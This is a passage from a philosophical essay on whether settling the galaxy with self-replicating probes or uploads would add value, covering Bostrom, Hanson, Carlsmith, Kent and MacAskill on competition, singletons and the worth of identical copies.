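| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a billion |

The later start allows 2.8 billion years for rocky planets to form and another 4.5 billion for a technological species to evolve, as on Earth. Taking over 99.9 per cent of galaxies needs only ten times as many launches as taking over half.

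Kipping points out that we may learn little from our existence alone about how much of the universe self-replicating probes have left untouched, because observers like us could exist only in regions the probes had not reached. He also considers a disputed rule that favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Under this rule, if civilisations and self-spreading technology become more common together, the favoured share of galaxies already taken over is about 63 per cent. This figure depends heavily on the rule, and Kipping notes that philosophers have no agreed theory of such reasoning.

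Assuming a constant speed is also optimistic. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would have to keep working for 25 million years with nowhere to refuel. That is 5,000 times the 5,000-year lifespan that Freitas hoped a well-maintained factory might reach.

If probes could survive the trip, how much they could reach would depend heavily on their speed. In Kipping's model, the volume within reach grows with the cube of the speed. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, but this requires travel at close to the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, probes could reach only about 20 million. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies reached, 99.9 per cent of the possible value would be lost.

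## Would competition to expand remove what makes life worth having?

Better engineering might fix runaway copying and worn-out workshops, but competition could still strip a galaxy of most of its value even if every machine worked as its makers intended. If many groups send out probes, those that put all their resources into spreading may get furthest. Most of the stars would then belong to the groups least interested in using them for anything except further expansion.

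Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that competition could do this to people as well as to probes. He criticizes what he calls the Panglossian belief that because evolution led from microbes to minds, and culture and technology then made people richer and healthier, the process will go on producing good things.

Bostrom objects that past progress may have been luck. Suppose life dies out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it begins, before intelligent observers evolve. All observers would then live on the remaining planets and look back on an unbroken run of success. We would therefore see such a run whether progress was likely or not. His second objection, which he develops further, is that even if progress was inevitable until now, the conditions that produced it could change. He argues that we have no good reason to be confident of avoiding a bad outcome, though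 he doesn't predict one.

### Minds that outsource everything, and minds that only work

Both of Bostrom's scenarios involve uploads. An upload is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as she did.

In one scenario, uploads copy themselves and take jobs. Engineers then learn to divide minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload finds it cheaper to rent arithmetic than to keep her own ability to add. She rents a language module to write her letters, and eventually an executive module that reads her goals and runs her affairs. Uploads who still do these things themselves enjoy it, but they earn less and make fewer copies, so they become rarer. The process could end in a rich and inventive economy in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because none of the machines could benefit from the wealth, not because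 machines would have replaced biological humans.

He admits that modules may have to fit one another so closely that bundles about the size of a human mind work best. Companies similarly keep a lot of work in-house because contracts and coordination cost money. Nobody knows how much minds would do themselves and how much they would outsource.

In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no time for love, jokes, games or music, because workers who bother with such things produce less. They spend their lives on dull, repetitive work that improves some measure of output in the eighth decimal place.

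Bostrom thinks people enjoy these things now because the underlying tastes once helped our ancestors reproduce. Today those tastes don't lead us to have as many children as we could. Few men, for example, donate to every sperm bank they can find. Given time, selection could change that, and Bostrom points to the Hutterites, a religious group that rejects birth control and whose women have nine children on average. Uploads would need far less time. A population of uploads that doubled every week would grow by a factor of about 4.5 quadrillion in a year. No economy could keep up, so unless someone limited copying, the average income would fall to roughly what it costs to keep an upload running.

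Some apparently useless traits and behaviours have survived fierce competition because they advertise strength or wealth. The peacock's tail is the usual example, and human music and poetry may be others. Bostrom doubts that their use as displays would preserve music and poetry among uploads. Uploads need no mates, and an auditor could inspect an upload's abilities directly, which would be more efficient than judging them from its poetry. Displays can also be worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own property.

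The mismatch between human tastes and reproductive success is well established, and so is the fact that faster copiers come to outnumber slower ones. But nobody has ever made an upload, so we can only guess whether consciousness or leisure would make one less productive.

### Outcompeted without dying out

Bostrom uses "eudaemonic" to describe agents that keep consciousness and do some things for their own sake. Non-eudaemonic rivals could drive them to extinction by taking their resources. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive for ever, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and its wealth kept shrinking. He considers this a disaster too, because the rivals would use up matter and energy that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

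Suppose the eudaemonic agents hold 1,000 star systems and never lose one, while their rivals grow from 1,000 systems to 999,000. The eudaemonic share falls from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If the eudaemonic agents would otherwise have settled all million systems, they have missed out on 99.9 per cent of them. If value is proportional to the number of systems they settle, this is almost as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks value has a low ceiling may feel that 1,000 flourishing systems are enough.

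Eudaemonic agents can be better off even if their share of the total shrinks. Bostrom allows that unconscious robots could benefit everyone if they increased the total. For example, if the eudaemonic agents would have reached only 500 systems without the robots' help, holding 1,000 is an improvement, even if that is only 0.1 per cent of the total.

### Who wins a race for the stars?

The economist Robin Hanson worked out what such a race would do to the racers. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of unsettled stars, so each star goes to whoever arrives first. Colonies have varied aims and act independently, and their technology has stopped improving. A "seed" lands at a star, builds up a colony and sends out more seeds. The expected number of its seeds that survive the next flight is

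*G* = *R*/(*C* × *A*),

where *R* is what the colony has to spend, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number it must launch for one to arrive.

Hanson shows that *G* settles at 1 at the very front of the wave. If two seeds survived on average, some colonists could launch sooner or fly further, lose one of the two, and still keep up their numbers. They would then pull ahead and become the new front. All the surplus therefore goes into speed. A colony that can make a million seeds sends them so far and so fast that, on average, 999,999 are lost.

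Colonists would also give up almost anything for tougher seeds. If a seed runs the same risk of destruction in every light year, making it twice as tough reduces the number needed to its square root. A million tougher seeds could then replace a trillion ordinary ones, so each would be worth a million times as much.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind use whatever supports fast growth, then leave to try to catch up, instead of settling down to build lasting civilisations. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected that this pressure would operate only at the borders, so the interior might be left alone. Hanson (1998) replied on a mailing list that he doubted the interior would stay untouched for long.

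In a later paper, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) observes that colonists can stay competitive even if they occasionally leave a few settlers behind. These settlers could fill the whole region once the front had passed. The race selects against them only weakly, so it would have little influence on what they valued. If the race affected only the outer 500 light years of a settled disc 50,000 light years in radius, 98 per cent of the disc would lie behind it. The settlers would have to live on the resources the racers left, so how much good they could do depends on how much fuel a fast launch uses.

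These results follow from the assumptions, but nobody knows whether the assumptions will hold. Hanson estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that they would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now.

### What a 1 per cent advantage can do

Suppose that half of all colonies belong to "burners", who spend everything on the next launch, and half to "savers", who keep something back to live on. In every generation, burners found 1.01 new colonies for each one that savers found. If savers start with a share *s*, after *n* generations their share of the newest colonies is

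*s*/(*s* + (1 − *s*) × 1.01ⁿ).

The table applies this to a journey of 100,000 light years, the width of the galaxy.

| Distance per hop | Generations | Savers' share if they start with half | Savers' share if one colony in a million starts as a burner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 light years | 25 | 44% | 99.9999% |
| 1,000 light years | 100 | 27% | 99.9997% |
| 100 light years | 1,000 | 0.005% | 98% |
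| 10 light years | 10,000 | about one part in 10⁴³ | about one part in 10³⁷ |

When colonists travel in short hops, even a very rare type with an advantage takes over almost completely, but the same advantage barely matters when the hops are long. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, criticises Hanson on similar grounds, because his colonists make many short hops, which gives selection time to work, whereas long-range settlement might involve only a few generations.

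An advantage in speed doesn't compound in this way, but it can still be decisive. Suppose two civilisations start a distance *d* apart and one spreads faster by a small fraction *ε*. The slower one reaches every star first within a ball about *d*/*ε* across, and the faster one reaches everything else first. If they start 10 light years apart and the advantage is 1 per cent, the slower one's ball is about 1,000 light years across, a small part of the galaxy. If the advantage is one part in a trillion, the ball is 10 trillion light years across, far larger than the region any probe could reach. So the outcome depends heavily on whether having good aims slows a civilisation by 1 per cent or by almost nothing.

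### Rivals who want the race itself

Keeping what makes life worth having might be almost no disadvantage in a competition to expand, because the people who choose the aims needn't do the competing themselves. In a talk in July 2025 called *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard. The guard does the work, but it serves the parents' values, and what they value is their children. Biological humans may become hopeless workers compared with machines, but machines could still compete on behalf of human values.

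Carlsmith then separates two problems that people often confuse. In the first, everyone would rather avoid the race. Suppose two civilisations would each get 10 units of what they want if both expanded slowly, and 6 if both raced. If only one races, it gets 12 and the other gets 2. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 6. Both would sign a treaty to expand slowly if they could trust each other to keep it. He is fairly hopeful that better technology will make such promises easier to trust.

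A treaty does not help against what he calls locust-like values, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Someone who wants to fill the universe with paperclips needs matter to make them, and so has a reason to agree not to waste it. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. It loses nothing it cares about by racing, so nobody can offer it anything to stop. A treaty would not end an arms race with locusts either, because they are happy to go on building weapons.

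Optimists about competition often rely on the assumption, described in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), that a group of people could gain about as much influence over the distant future as an AI with alien aims and similar resources, by using a strategy analogous to the AI's. This influence must be flexible, so that the group can decide later how to use it. A utilitarian competing with a paperclip-maker could copy its every move until all the stars had owners, then start making people happy. But if winning requires burning the stars, the utilitarian could copy the strategy and have no resources left for making people happy.

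Carlsmith lists other ways the assumption could fail. Good agents may refuse to lie, or may find that the winning strategy involves great suffering. They may have frail human bodies to protect. They may spend time and effort making sure their descendants share their values, while a rival who doesn't care what its descendants want can skip that work. A rival who doesn't stop to think may act first. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai adds that people can't copy a strategy too complex for them to understand. Christiano worries that people may hand their resources to an AI with bad aims because they think at the time that it's a good idea.

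Carlsmith admits that he has chosen the rival to suit his argument. We can nearly always conceive of values that would have a competitive advantage over ours, but that doesn't mean anyone will hold them. Few people today want growth for its own sake and nothing else. He answers that locust values come in degrees. Any group that starts to treat growth as an end in itself, even slightly, may gain a slight advantage, and the table shows how much difference a slight advantage can make.

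How much locusts could take also depends on whether settlers can defend what they have. In his 2008 essay, Hanson assumes they can, because sending an invasion between stars takes far more resources than repelling one. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks defence is about 80 per cent likely to have the advantage in space, and estimates that letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20 per cent of the value. Carlsmith is surprised that people feel so sure about interstellar war. The 20 per cent estimate also seems too low, because a strong defence protects only stars that someone has already settled, and locusts might reach the others first. Another danger mentioned in the comments is vacuum decay, a speculative physical collapse that would destroy everything it spread through. If it is possible, a group with very few resources could start it.

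### What might survive the competition?

Carlsmith doesn't assume that a universe of locusts would be worthless. They would probably be extremely intelligent, because they would have to build spaceships and outwit rivals. An audience member pointed out, however, that a mindless blight might spread just as well, at least until it met a clever opponent. Perhaps any mind that models itself and the world is conscious, in which case competition couldn't remove consciousness without removing ability. That would count against Bostrom's first scenario, but not conclusively, because a single arithmetic module need not model itself, and the whole economy of modules might not either. Even if all such minds are conscious, the second scenario remains possible, in which the workers are conscious and miserable. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, and he notes that missiles and factories are efficient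 without being especially beautiful.

Competition doesn't always make everything the same. Plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean, yet no single type has replaced the rest. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, explains this partly by frequency-dependent selection. As one type becomes common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses, and its advantage shrinks. In the example above, suppose burners gained 1 per cent per generation while they were rare and lost 1 per cent once nearly everyone was a burner, with the advantage falling steadily in between. The two types would then settle at half each. But variety alone, as among plankton, doesn't show that anyone's life is good.

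Beren's more ambitious argument is that competition produced human kindness. Groups that cooperate beat lone individuals, and affection, anger at cheats and a sense of justice help hold groups together. Beren expects societies of AIs to face similar pressures, but only if the agents have roughly equal power, can gain from trade and remember who cheated. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, or they would have no use for general rules such as "do not steal".

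Whether they will meet again matters most on a frontier. Suppose two colonies each get 3 units a round by cooperating and 1 when both cheat, while a colony that cheats a trusting partner gets 5 once and is never trusted again. If *δ* is the chance of another round, cooperation pays when

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which means that *δ* must be at least one half. Hanson expects colonies at the leading edge to have very little to do with one another, so *δ* there could be close to zero. In the settled interior, neighbours might deal with each other for millions of years. If Beren is right, we should expect kindness mainly behind the front.

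Commenters on Beren's talk doubt that useful cooperation is what we care about. One observes that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another distinguishes friends from allies who would betray you as soon as it benefited them. A third points out how humans have treated the other animals on Earth, which have too little power to be useful partners. Beren accepts that competition doesn't reliably produce goodness, and that the cooperation it produces may leave humans out. Human history shows that competition can produce love and fairness, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens, because it is a single case and one we could hardly have failed to observe.

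### Poor, strange and possibly content

Hanson thinks people are too quick to condemn descendants who live differently. In a passage quoted in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 18*, he compares them to parents tempted to disown a child. Those parents should first find out how the child lives and whether the value it has rejected is really central to their own values. Foragers despised the lives of farmers, and farmers despised the lives of industrial workers. He says that anyone who still rejects the future after looking at it closely may be right to do so.

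Hanson's frontier colonists lead hard lives without luxuries, as most humans have throughout history, and he thinks they could still find happiness and nobility in them. In the discussion below the notes, he says much the same about uploads, who might have to work long hours to survive but need never be hungry, cold or ill. He adds that being poor is not the same as being a slave. A critic answers that competition would weed out uploads who let comfort distract them from work. Hanson agrees that their surroundings couldn't be too distracting, but thinks they could still be luxurious.

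Hanson's reply to Bostrom's second scenario is a good one. Bostrom assumes that the most productive work would be joyless, but people often work better at things they enjoy, and selection might favour uploads who loved their jobs. If so, we would have to decide whether a life of contented labour is a good one. A hedonist could say yes, while an objective-list theorist might object that it lacks friendship, play and knowledge sought for its own sake. Hanson's reply doesn't work for the first scenario, because a descendant who feels nothing has no point of view for us to consider.

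### A single power to stop the race

Bostrom considers whether eudaemonic agents could protect themselves without a central power. They could try to stop rivals from arising. Error-correcting codes might prevent random mutations, but people also change as they learn, and a society that forbade all experiment would be bad. Besides, some people alive today would happily give up their leisure and make endless copies of themselves if they could.

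He argues that it would be better to change which traits are rewarded. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that stay whole. He doesn't think a free market would do this by itself. Stronger rivals might ignore property rights, values might drift over the generations, and a million people could all want eudaemonic life to continue while each left the others to pay for it.

A single country or colony that adopted such taxes would grow more slowly than its rivals, so selection would operate between countries instead. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could keep the policy going. This could be a democratic world government, a permanent alliance, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. Hanson (2003) agrees that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without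 unified control.

Both men's conclusion is conditional. A singleton may not be needed if the type worth protecting is also the most productive, or if settlers can easily defend a fair share of the stars. Bostrom also describes a war in which eudaemonic agents join the winning alliance and secure a permanent place in it. But he counts that alliance as a kind of singleton, and thinks peaceful agreement would create one with far fewer resources.

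The greatest danger of a singleton, as Bostrom himself says, is that it could be an oppressive regime that covers the world and never ends. He leaves open whether anyone should promote one now. Carlsmith adds the risks of stagnation and sameness, and compares a power that crushes every potential rival to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children. He also warns that people who argue for central control tend to picture their favourite version of it. A civilisation that had given up competing would be vulnerable if it met locusts from elsewhere, though he suspects that nobody is within reach.

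Suppose that open competition would achieve 30 per cent of the best possible value, a good singleton 90 per cent, and a tyranny nothing. Trying for a singleton is then worthwhile if the chance of getting a good one is above one in three. If the tyranny would be as bad as −50 per cent, the chance has to be above 57 per cent. Despite these risks, Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require strong limits on competition, at least against locusts.

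Nobody has good estimates of any of these numbers. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helps run workshops on what happens after AI can do all human work, says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that thinking in this area is very undeveloped. He also says he has yet to hear an especially plausible path on which human interests still count.

People may also have to decide whether to restrain the race before they see how it turns out. Hanson argues that while the economy around the Earth is still growing quickly, later and better ships can overtake colonists who break the rules. Once that growth slows and enough colonists with different aims are far away and moving fast, threats and rewards from home can no longer reach them in time.

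## When does expansion add value, and when is it mere growth?

Whether people should restrain a race for the stars or try to win it depends on what the winners would do with them. Case B leaves this open, because it requires only that machines built from local material settle the galaxy. They could do that in at least five ways:

- The probes feel nothing and only copy themselves.
- Each probe also carries an archive of human books, music and films, which nobody reads.
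- Each probe runs a simulation of the same happy life, over and over.
- The probes found societies, each with its own people and customs.
- People settle a thousand star systems and leave the other hundred billion or so alone.

| What happens | Hedonism | Preference theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes only copy themselves | No value | None, unless they truly want to copy | No value |
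| Probes carry archives | None until someone enjoys them | Perhaps some, if wishes about one's legacy still count after death | None until someone learns from them |
| Probes repeat one happy life | Good | Good, if that person gets what she wants | Good, if her knowledge and friendships are real |
| Probes found varied societies | Good, if people there are happy | Good, if they get what they want | Good, if their lives are rich |
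| A small settlement | Good, on a small scale | Good, on a small scale | Good, on a small scale |

Expansion by probes that only copy themselves is mere growth. If each probe has value *v*, then *N* of them have value *N* × *v*, so if *v* is zero, the total is zero however many there are. This calculation could mislead if the whole had value that its parts lacked. A poem may have literary merit though its individual letters have none, but a galaxy of identical probes is more like one letter repeated 100 billion times.

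People might also be wrong to think the probes feel nothing. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they have faint experiences, and that each probe's experiences would be worth a tenth of a human life. The expected value of 100 billion probes is then ten million human lives. If the experiences were equally unpleasant instead, the expected value would be minus ten million, and because the probes share a design, probably all of them would suffer or none would. Cooper (2014), in *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes*, holds that people must take responsibility for what such machines do. That responsibility should include finding out beforehand whether the probes can suffer.

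An archive has instrumental value for anyone who may one day find it, but that value soon stops growing as more archives are added. If each archive has an even chance of lasting a billion years, independently of the rest, thirty of them reduce the chance of losing everything in that time to about one in a billion. If there are 100 billion archives, the rest add almost nothing.

If the probes create people, whether expansion adds value again depends on how we compare populations. Suppose Earth has eight billion people whose lives are worth 80 units each, and the probes add 100 billion lives worth 81 each. Total welfare rises by 8.1 trillion units, but average welfare rises only to about 80.9. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 100, each new life lowers the total value by 19 units.

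### Arguments for filling the galaxy

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives the best-known argument that settling space would be enormously valuable. It has four premises:

1. The resources within reach could support a vast number of lives.
2. Those lives would be worth living.
3. A good life counts for no less because many others exist.
4. It counts for no less because it comes later.

For the first premise, Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If computers around each star performed 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a person took 10¹⁷ operations a second, then 10³⁸ people could live there at once. Each second of delay would mean roughly 10²⁹ fewer lives. If ten billion biological people lived around each star instead, each second of delay would mean more than 10¹³ fewer lives.

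Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed in settling space. If a settled supercluster would flourish for a billion years, delaying settlement by ten million years loses 1 per cent of its value. Raising the risk of never settling it by one percentage point loses as much in expectation, and people could not realistically cause a ten-million-year delay.

The argument doesn't support making more copies of probes or unread archives, because the second premise requires lives. The third premise is the most disputed. Bostrom allows that diversity may be part of what is good, and that it becomes harder to add to as the population grows. He needs only some other large part of the good to keep adding up. Someone who thinks all value has a low ceiling can still reject the conclusion.

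It is also unclear how much is being wasted. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a star radiates away only about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its lifetime. A civilisation that could turn matter into energy would therefore lose little by letting the stars shine for now. It might even gain by waiting, because the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. They estimate that the same energy could eventually power up to 10³⁰ times as much computation. If so, the greater loss from delay comes from distant galaxies, which the expansion of the universe is carrying out of reach.

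People who care only about those who already exist, or who will exist anyway, have a different reason to hurry, because they value expansion most if people now alive survive to enjoy it. Bostrom thinks that even a 1 per cent chance of billions of years of greatly improved life could be worth a great deal to them, so they must weigh the danger of moving too fast against the danger of dying of old age first. Case A would make hurrying somewhat less urgent, because about 61 per cent of people would survive the next 1,000 years, although probes flying at a tenth of the speed of light would have travelled at most 100 light years by then.

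Ellery argues more briefly that if every human life is a good, then expanding the "human" species, in whatever form, increases good. The premise is too strong, since a life of unrelieved agony isn't good for the person who lives it. Bostrom assumes only that the future lives would be worthwhile. Ellery's phrase "in whatever form" is a bigger problem, because it could include descendants that feel nothing, whose lives would not be good for them merely because their ancestors were human. Even if the descendants are happy, the conclusion follows only if the value of separate lives can be added together.

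Ellery also argues that people would eventually have to leave for another star to survive. They could protect the Earth as the Sun brightens by moving it outwards, using a large asteroid to transfer energy from Jupiter to the Earth about a million times, once every 6,000 years. But this would not help once the Sun had shrunk to a white dwarf.

Expansion also helps protect humanity against nearer disasters, if settlements can support themselves and don't all fail together. Suppose each settlement has an independent 10 per cent risk of dying out in the next century. With one settlement, humanity's risk of extinction is 10 per cent. With two it is 1 per cent, and with five it is 0.001 per cent. If there is also a 1 per cent risk of a disaster that would destroy every settlement, such as a runaway probe, no number of settlements brings the total below 1 per cent. A few distant settlements would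 therefore protect humanity almost as well as a full galaxy of them.

In *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation*, Crawford (2015) thinks a civilisation confined to one solar system would eventually run out of new ideas. Following John Locke, Crawford holds that people have to discover genuinely new things because they can't imagine them. A telescope may never settle whether a distant planet has life, because the gases in its air could have causes that only a visit would reveal. Settlements could also try ways of living that nobody on Earth has tried.

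The chance to learn new things is a good reason to explore space, but a weaker reason to occupy every system. We will probably learn less from the hundredth barren moon than from the first, and a visiting probe can study it without dismantling it. Mathematicians make discoveries without new observations, so stagnation at home is far from certain. And the data that probes record add to knowledge only if someone understands them.

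### Does a second identical life count?

People who agree about wellbeing can still disagree about probes that repeat one happy life. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines Alice, a dying woman of 21. Technicians can scan her brain and run the rest of her life on a computer. They could run that life *N* times, or run the lives of *N* different patients once each. All the lives would be equally good, and no run would affect the outside world or any other run. (If a lone simulated life seems too lonely or too deceived to be good, "Alice" can stand for a whole community.)

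Copying Alice would probably be cheaper than scanning many different people. If a scan costs 100 units and a run costs 1, a budget of 10,000 buys one life each for 99 people, or 9,900 lives for Alice. If every run counts in full, the technicians should choose Alice. Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion Alices would be as good as a billion different people, and describes two alternatives. Under "replication inferiority", the copies are worth less than the same number of different lives. Under "replication futility", running Alice's life many times is worth no more than running it once.

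The table gives these answers as functions of the number of copies, with Alice's first life worth 1. The three middle rows are possible forms of inferiority. The last column gives the expected value of a 1 per cent chance of 100 copies.

| Value of *N* copies | 2 copies | 10 copies | 100 billion copies | 1% chance of 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N* (all count in full) | 2 | 10 | 100 billion | 1 |
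| *N*/(1 + *N*/10⁹) | 2 | 10 | 990 million | 1 |
| log₂(1 + *N*) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 37 | 0.07 |
| 10(1 − 0.9ᴺ) | 1.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 (only the first counts) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last column comes from a thought experiment in Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. A hundred identical copies of our world run on separate computers, and their owner is short of money. The owner can keep one copy for certain or gamble on a 1 per cent chance of saving all hundred, losing them all otherwise. If all copies count in full, the options are equally good. Wei Dai prefers to keep one copy for certain, and takes this as a sign that extra copies add little.

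But many people would make the same choice if the hundred worlds were all different, because they would hate to risk losing everything. So the preference may reflect attitudes to risk more than views about copies. In the comments, one reader imagines fifty more copies that are safe elsewhere. If only the first copy counts, the owner could then switch off all hundred and spend the money on a party without losing anything of value, but the reader would still rather keep them running.

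The view that repeated experiences add nothing is harder to defend for pain than for joy. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether it would be wrong to copy a brain in severe pain. If identical brains share a single experience, the copy adds no pain, and making it does not seem wrong. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already. On this view, nobody could then cause any new pain or pleasure. Bostrom concludes that two identical brains have two experiences. Someone could accept this and still say that repeated joy adds no value, but they would have to explain why repeated pain makes things worse.

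The formula 10(1 − 0.9ᴺ) does little better if it applies to suffering as well, since a billion identical people in agony would be only ten times as bad as one. A formula that stays close to *N* until the numbers are enormous avoids this problem in ordinary cases. MacAskill proposes such a view, developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). He compares possible kinds of experience to colours on a wheel. Each good experience lights up its own colour and those nearby, but no spot can get brighter than a fixed limit, so a good world must contain many different kinds of good experience.

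How much this counts against a galaxy of Alices depends on how many copies it takes to get halfway to the limit, which nobody knows. MacAskill suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions, or 10³⁶. If that number replaces 10⁹ in the table's second formula, 100 billion Alices count almost in full. But 10³⁸ Alices, enough to fill Bostrom's supercluster, would be worth only about 1 per cent as much as if each counted in full. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why there should be a limit at all, since a logarithm also gives each new copy less value than the last. But with a logarithm, enough copies of a barely good life would outweigh any finite utopia.

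MacAskill also shows that anyone who prefers a varied population to copies of its happiest member must accept that something besides people's levels of wellbeing makes a world better. His argument starts with a world of many different people who all live well. Raising everyone to the level of the happiest would be better for most and worse for none. The resulting world would have the same levels of wellbeing as a world of equally many copies of the happiest person. If only those levels matter, these two worlds are equally good, so the world of copies is better than the original varied one.

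The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that nobody benefits from this extra variety. MacAskill replies in *The Saturation View: some responses* that most people would choose a long life of varied wonderful experiences over one that repeated its best moment, even though some of its moments would be less good. *The Reified Referent* defends Thornley's point that a pattern nobody may ever experience can't be valuable in itself. MacAskill's comparison with a single life is weak, because one person lives through all the variety in that life, while nobody lives through all the lives in a galaxy. If variety across lives is valuable in itself, that value is impersonal, so Alice's billionth life can be as good for her as her first, even if it adds less to the world.

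Near-copies pose a problem as well as exact copies. If a brief change in the shade of one pixel made a life count as new, a planner could fill the galaxy with Alices who differed by one pixel each. Kent argues that nearly identical lives must be worth nearly the same as identical ones, which requires some measure of how similar two lives are. Such a measure could be dangerous, because people might use it to claim that members of a group they dislike are all alike. Kent suggests treating any two people alive today as infinitely different, but is less sure about two worker ants.

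Even someone who doubts that variety has final value has a reason to prefer varied societies. Suppose Alice's galaxy would contain 10 per cent more wellbeing than a varied one, but would be worth almost nothing if only the first copy counts. The varied galaxy is then the better bet for anyone who thinks there is more than a 9 per cent chance that only the first copy counts. If copying is 100 times more efficient, as in the example with the scans, that chance would have to be above 99 per cent.

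### Values that need contact

Some of the goods that expansion might bring depend on messages getting home. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how many settlements could ever send one. Because the universe is expanding ever faster, even light that leaves us now can reach only galaxies that are currently within about 16.6 billion light years. Suppose that probes travel at a constant fraction *v* of light speed, and that a new settlement at distance *R* exchanges *n* messages with home, one after another. The flight and the messages use up that range:

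*R*/*v* + *nR* = 16.6 billion light years.

The share of settlements near enough to exchange *n* messages is therefore 1/(1 + *vn*)³.

| Speed of expansion | Settlements that can never signal home | Settlements that can signal home and get a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 25% | 58% |
| 26% of light speed | 50% | 28% |
| 50% of light speed | 70% | 12.5% |
| Close to light speed | 87.5% | 4% |

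This limit doesn't apply within the Milky Way, because gravity holds the galaxy together, though a message could take 100,000 years to cross it. But contact is limited even with nearby galaxies. Olson calculates that a settlement in NGC 300, about six million light years away, could only ever exchange some 2,770 messages with us.

Sandberg and colleagues think that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, but that the value of distant expansion depends on whether a goal requires contact. Settling beyond the largest group of galaxies that gravity will keep together adds little if the goal is knowledge shared across a whole civilisation. It is still worthwhile if the goal is happiness or beauty wherever it occurs. A civilisation whose goals have an upper limit might be content to stay at home and wait.

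A happy society beyond the point of no contact is as good for its members as one near Earth. It would still protect humanity against extinction, but its discoveries would never reach Earth. Olson uses Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet but collects distant resources to calculate and build better defences. It would gain nothing from resources beyond the range of any signal, so it would stop expanding there. Expansion would continue without limit if the settlers of each galaxy had their own reasons to settle the next, even if their values had drifted far from those on Earth.

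Olson compares these settlements to great-great-grandchildren, whom people can care about without expecting to meet them. This is a good answer to the question of why we should value what we will never see. But people usually hope that their great-great-grandchildren will be happy, and nobody would ever learn whether those in the distant settlements were.

### Growth, life and complexity for their own sake

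On some views, expansion can be good even if nobody is there to enjoy it. Likavčan (2025), in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, describes the biocentric ethics of Michael Mautner, who holds that life is uniquely complex and fragile, and that its natural purpose is to perpetuate itself. This view is most attractive when very little life is left. If the last living thing in the universe were a patch of moss, many people would think it wrong to crush it for fun, even though moss feels nothing.

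The claim that more life is always better is harder to accept when there is a great deal of life. It implies that a galaxy of pond scum is better than one Earth with all its people and forests. Seeding dead planets with microbes could also lead, after a few billion years, to animals that mostly starve or get eaten. Living things reproduce, but that doesn't show that reproduction is good. Even a biocentrist may see no value in self-replicating probes, since Mautner is concerned with passing on genetic material, which the probes lack.

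The philosopher Luciano Floridi extends moral concern much further. In his information ethics, anything that exists can be understood as a body of information and has a minimal worth, which other considerations can override. On this view, destroying or impoverishing such things is bad. This would explain why it seems wrong to burn the only copy of a manuscript that nobody will ever read, and it gives the archives some value even if nobody finds them. The view is hardest to accept for rubbish, because a crushed can and a mouldy sandwich are also bodies of information, and it seems odd to owe them even a little respect.

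Someone who valued complexity might want to measure worth in bits, though Floridi doesn't. The copying probes would do badly on that measure. The plans for Freitas's probe fill about 9 trillion bits, and describing 100 billion identical probes, leaving out their locations, takes only about 37 more bits to specify how many there are. Random noise would do very well, since a book of random letters takes more bits to describe than an equally long novel. So the value can't lie in the number of bits alone.

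Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, comes closest to treating growth as a final good. Its founders argued that physics favours systems that capture and use up more energy, and that civilisation should speed this tendency up. The best argument for the movement is that growth in energy and technology has historically come with longer lives, less hunger and more knowledge. But these are reasons to value growth for what it brings. If using up energy were good in itself, a star would be valuable just for burning, and a galaxy of machines with locust-like values might be the ideal future. Many supporters also want consciousness to spread, but that goal depends on whether the machines are conscious, and the amount of energy they use is secondary.

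### Leaving worlds alone

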